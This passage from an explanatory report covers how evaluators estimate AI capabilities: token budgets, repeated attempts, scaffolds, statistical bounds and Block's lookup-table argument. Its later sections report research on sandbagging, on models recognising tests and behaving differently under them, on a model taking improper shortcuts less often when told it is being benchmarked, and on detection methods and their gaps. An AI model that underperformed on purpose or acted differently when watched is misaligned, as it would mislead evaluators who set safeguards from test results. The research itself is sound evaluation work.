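Both uses depend on the trend among these 19 models holding elsewhere, which Ivanov calls far from certain. Closed models may behave differently, and developers who faced a limit would put more effort into methods it didn't restrict. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it misses the one-off jump that came with the move to reasoning, which Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 captures. The next new training method could produce a similar jump that loss would not predict.

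Loss is even less useful for a system that isn't simply a language model. A chess program or a robot controller may not assign probabilities to text. A language model with a search engine, a memory and a team of copies has the same pretraining loss as the bare model, although it can do much more. For such a system, METR's method at least tests the whole system, which either completes the task or fails.

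## What observed performance leaves out

A system that writes a working program has shown that it can write one, unless it got lucky or had memorised the answer. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the system may have run out of time, misread the instructions, needed a tool it didn't have, or deliberately underperformed. Estimates based on observed performance therefore tend to be too low. How low depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, attempts or extra training that an evaluator uses to bring out what a system can do.

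### More attempts and more computation

If a system succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task, an observer who watches one attempt will almost certainly see a failure. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

That gain depends on the attempts being independent. A system that scores 2% on a benchmark of 100 tasks might have a 2% chance on every task, in which case it would solve about 87 of them given 100 attempts at each. Or it might always solve the same two tasks and never the others, in which case extra attempts would add nothing. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually end the same way, which suggests that real systems are often closer to the second case.

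Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good tests can pick out the one working program among 100, but a patient given 100 different diagnoses cannot tell which is right.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra effort adds to models' performance. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They took six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, gave them more tokens per task than evaluators usually allow, and let them submit up to 999 answers. The models attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five times without.

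The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The last column compares a model's first answer with the best of all its answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
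| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two large gains from bigger budgets varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

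The last column is an upper bound on the scores a user would get. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer of models that had received no feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Newer models usually gain more from a large token budget, so a fixed budget can hide part of the progress between generations. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated that one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Among leading models from the past year, the estimated growth trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget first cuts off the longest tasks, which are the ones that separate the newest models from their predecessors.

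### Different software around the same model

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a full plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

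On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool, so the tools may account for part of the difference.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. On the harder questions, the gap was only 6 points for GPT-5.5, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a leading model will show its full ability in any available scaffold.

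Scaffolds also change which tasks a model solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five agents that all used GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The five agents had only 52 solved problems in common. The best agent missed 37 problems that at least one of the others solved, and the other agents each missed between 65 and 82 such problems. Some of these differences are probably chance, since the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Even so, anyone who tested GPT-4o in only one of these scaffolds would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve dozens of the problems.

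Forecasters also have to allow for the effect of scaffolding. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that the best agents at the start of 2026 would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with an optimised one.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Unequal elicitation can also make a weaker model score higher than a stronger one. If one student has practised on past papers and another hasn't, the difference in their marks reflects practice as well as ability. Language models differ in the same way because some developers train on far more test-like material than others do.

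Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this difference by giving every model the same practice. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of 61 open-weight models on the training questions for each of 24 benchmarks, making 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each benchmark, they then tested the copies trained for it and compared their ranking with that of the original models.

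Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without preparation, tau between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, which means that they agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With equal preparation, it averaged 0.76, or agreement on about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest outlier, a set of factual questions called NQ-Open, went from an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks to 0.74.

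Equal preparation also made the scores look more like the product of a single ability. Their main component explained 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% after it, so some apparent differences between kinds of ability may be differences in how much the models had practised. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A range that wide favours a strong common factor, but it can't explain the increase because it was the same before and after fine-tuning.

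Perplexity before fine-tuning also predicted the rankings after it better for base models, with an average tau of 0.78, than for models that had already learned to follow instructions, with 0.51. This fits the evidence from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that prediction error is informative mainly when models have had similar later training.

These rankings should be more useful than ordinary ones to someone who plans to adapt a model to a particular job, but a buyer who will use the model as it is needs the ordinary scores. The method also requires permission to train the model, which some companies don't readily give, and a set of training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the effect on today's leading systems could be larger or smaller.

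### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose an evaluator has tried hard to elicit an ability and has seen no success in n attempts. If the true chance of success per attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is close to 3/n for large n.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
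|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task in each condition. A model could fail all five and still have a 45% chance of success on the next attempt. Even after 300 straight failures, its success rate could be about 1%. At that rate, someone who needs only one success and can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting it.

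The bound is reliable only if the attempts are independent. If an evaluator runs each of 30 prompts ten times, and the ten runs always end the same way, the 300 failures provide only as much information as 30, and the bound is 9.5%. New prompts are therefore more useful than repeats of old ones.

An estimated success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI has a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had watched 300 failures at 10 million tokens could have concluded that the success rate at that budget was probably below 1%, but would have learned nothing about the rate at 30 million or more.

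Failures are better evidence of a model's limits once extra effort has stopped helping. AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether they keep solving harder tasks as the budget grows. If they do, the score is only a lower bound. A plateau makes a real limit more likely, but a different kind of effort may still help. On HealthBench, larger budgets added almost nothing, while repeated answers added 14 points.

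An evaluator can also look at easier versions of the task. If a system can't add two-digit numbers with any prompt, tool or budget, it is very unlikely to be able to add ten-digit ones. It is much less clear that a system lacks the ability when it solves every part of a problem separately but fails the whole.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

A system can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Experiments have shown that language models can do this. A model that sandbagged on a test for dangerous abilities would seem safer than it is, and its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

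To behave differently in a test, a model usually has to recognise it, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each closed model family (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model did best.

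These figures show how well the models can recognise tests when asked to look for them. They don't show how often the models look for tests unprompted, or whether doing so would change their behaviour. The measures of test awareness also seem largely unrelated to one another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several of them across 37 open models and finds only one significant correlation among 15 pairs. A high score for recognising tests is therefore poor evidence that a model's results are unreliable.

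A more direct method is to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this for six models at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. The tests were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests made them look worse than they were.

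Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the test had a large effect. Success rose when they were told the correct purpose and fell when they were told a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated the purpose incorrectly. A model's guess about what an evaluator wants may therefore distort results more than its awareness of being tested does.

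A small experiment in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems to show the opposite. Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. According to the post, the result is very tentative. The added line also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's.

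Both studies are about how agents behave, which is closer to propensity than to capability. They still matter for capability estimates, because an agent that stops when it wrongly suspects a trap, or takes a shortcut when it thinks nobody minds, gets a score that doesn't reflect its skill.

More realistic tests should reduce the problem, but they are hard to make. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026). Models that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the test half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time. When the researchers used more computation to make the simulations lifelike, these rates rose to 26% and 6%.

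Ahlqvist and colleagues also caution that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. An evaluator who searches transcripts for remarks about being tested gets only a lower bound on how often the model noticed.

### What response patterns can reveal

A system that underperforms on only some items may leave a trace in its pattern of passes and failures. Item response theory gives the probability of any such pattern, so an evaluator can check whether the actual one is suspiciously unlikely. The usual measure is

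fit = (log-probability of the actual pattern − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

where the expected value and the standard deviation are those for an ordinary test-taker of the same estimated ability.

In the earlier test of five items, the system that passed the three easiest has a fit of about +1.0, which means its results are slightly more orderly than average. The system that failed the two easiest and passed the three hardest has the same estimated ability but a fit of −4.4.

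Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check on HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests. They instructed models to be far more cautious than usual, either throughout a test or in only part of it, and set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording of the instruction, when the model changed its behaviour in only part of the test, but only 35% when the model changed it throughout.

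Past records fill much of this gap. When the researchers also compared a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model, they caught 84% of the uniform cases. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind, though they also produce at least as many false alarms as one check alone.

False alarms are a serious problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models underperform selectively. A check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 9 sandbagging models and 99 others, so more than nine out of ten flags will be wrong. An odd pattern can also have causes other than sandbagging, such as faulty test items or a system built differently from the reference models.

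Detection would probably be harder for capabilities than this experiment suggests, because the experiment measured refusals rather than skill and the models were following a simple instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that they did not test models trained to evade such checks.

Better statistics can't distinguish a strong system from an honest but weaker one if both give each possible answer in a test with the same probability. Any check of those answers will flag both systems equally often. An evaluator can tell them apart only with other evidence, such as earlier results, behaviour in real use, or access to the system itself.

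### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of this problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have written down every possible conversation of that length in which one side replies sensibly. After each message, the machine only finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line.

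Block used this machine against the view that being intelligent is the same as being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's test for machines. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large enough table could contain a sensible reply for every point in each of them.
2. A machine with this table would reply as sensibly as an intelligent person in every possible test of that length, including the tests that nobody ever gives it.
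3. The machine only looks up replies, and a machine that only does this is not intelligent.
4. Therefore the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

A critic can reject the third step and call the machine intelligent, however strangely it works. Block thinks any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them.

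The more common objection is that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁸¹ possible 27-word messages, about ten times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those messages are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion made sense, there would be 10⁸¹ sensible messages of 30 words. Block replies that the argument is about what intelligence means, so the machine only has to be conceivable.

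Real machines have limited storage, so evaluators can sometimes rule out the possibility that a system has memorised every answer. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add. A language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, so it can store at most a tiny fraction of the answers. If it adds 100 randomly chosen pairs correctly, evaluators can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 97%. The model must therefore have some general method of adding such numbers.

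This reasoning fails when the test is small and fixed. A lookup table with 300 rows can answer every question in a 300-question benchmark, and a model that saw the questions and answers during training may contain something like that table. The best protection is to test with new questions drawn at random from a set too large to memorise.

Observed answers don't show which general method a system uses. One program might add any two numbers, while another adds numbers of up to ten digits correctly and returns zero for anything longer. A million random tests with ten-digit numbers would give identical results for both, but a single test with eleven-digit numbers would reveal the difference. Block's machine is limited in the same way. An observer would be right to say that it can hold a conversation for an hour, but it can't continue beyond that.

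Behaviour on tested inputs doesn't determine behaviour on others, so every estimate of capability assumes that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. Drawing the test cases at random from the work the system will actually do makes this assumption much safer, as long as the work doesn't change and the system doesn't behave differently when tested.

### What internal access and further training add

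Block's conclusion suggests examining a system's internal workings. If an analyst could find the part of a network that adds numbers and show that it works for numbers of any length, this would support predictions about sums that nobody has tried. Researchers can't yet do this for most of a large model's abilities, but they have had more success detecting particular states. Li and colleagues cite studies that found signs of test awareness in models' internal activity, and others in which researchers changed models' behaviour by strengthening or weakening those signs.

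Anthropic uses such readings in its own safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used them to link awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The transcripts alone would not have revealed this. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell how far to correct the results, or in which direction.

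*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared internal readings with further training. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Using outputs and internal readings, the second team classified only one model correctly. It missed an underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. The internal readings were more promising than the outputs, but they also gave false alarms and were hard to interpret.

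Training worked better. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on a single correct demonstration of a test question, every underperforming model returned to full performance. But some honest models also improved, so the second team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Those false alarms hardly matter to someone who wants to know what a model can do, because a large improvement after one example shows that the ability was mostly there already, whether the model had been hiding it or had misunderstood the task. But a model can learn something new from the thousands of examples that Zhang and colleagues used, and the result then measures what the model could do with more training.

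The method has been tested only on underperforming models derived from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models which underperform for their own reasons may be harder to restore. The method also needs a correct demonstration, which in this study came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. Evaluators of the strongest existing system have no stronger model to use, and they may not find a person who can demonstrate the hardest tasks either.
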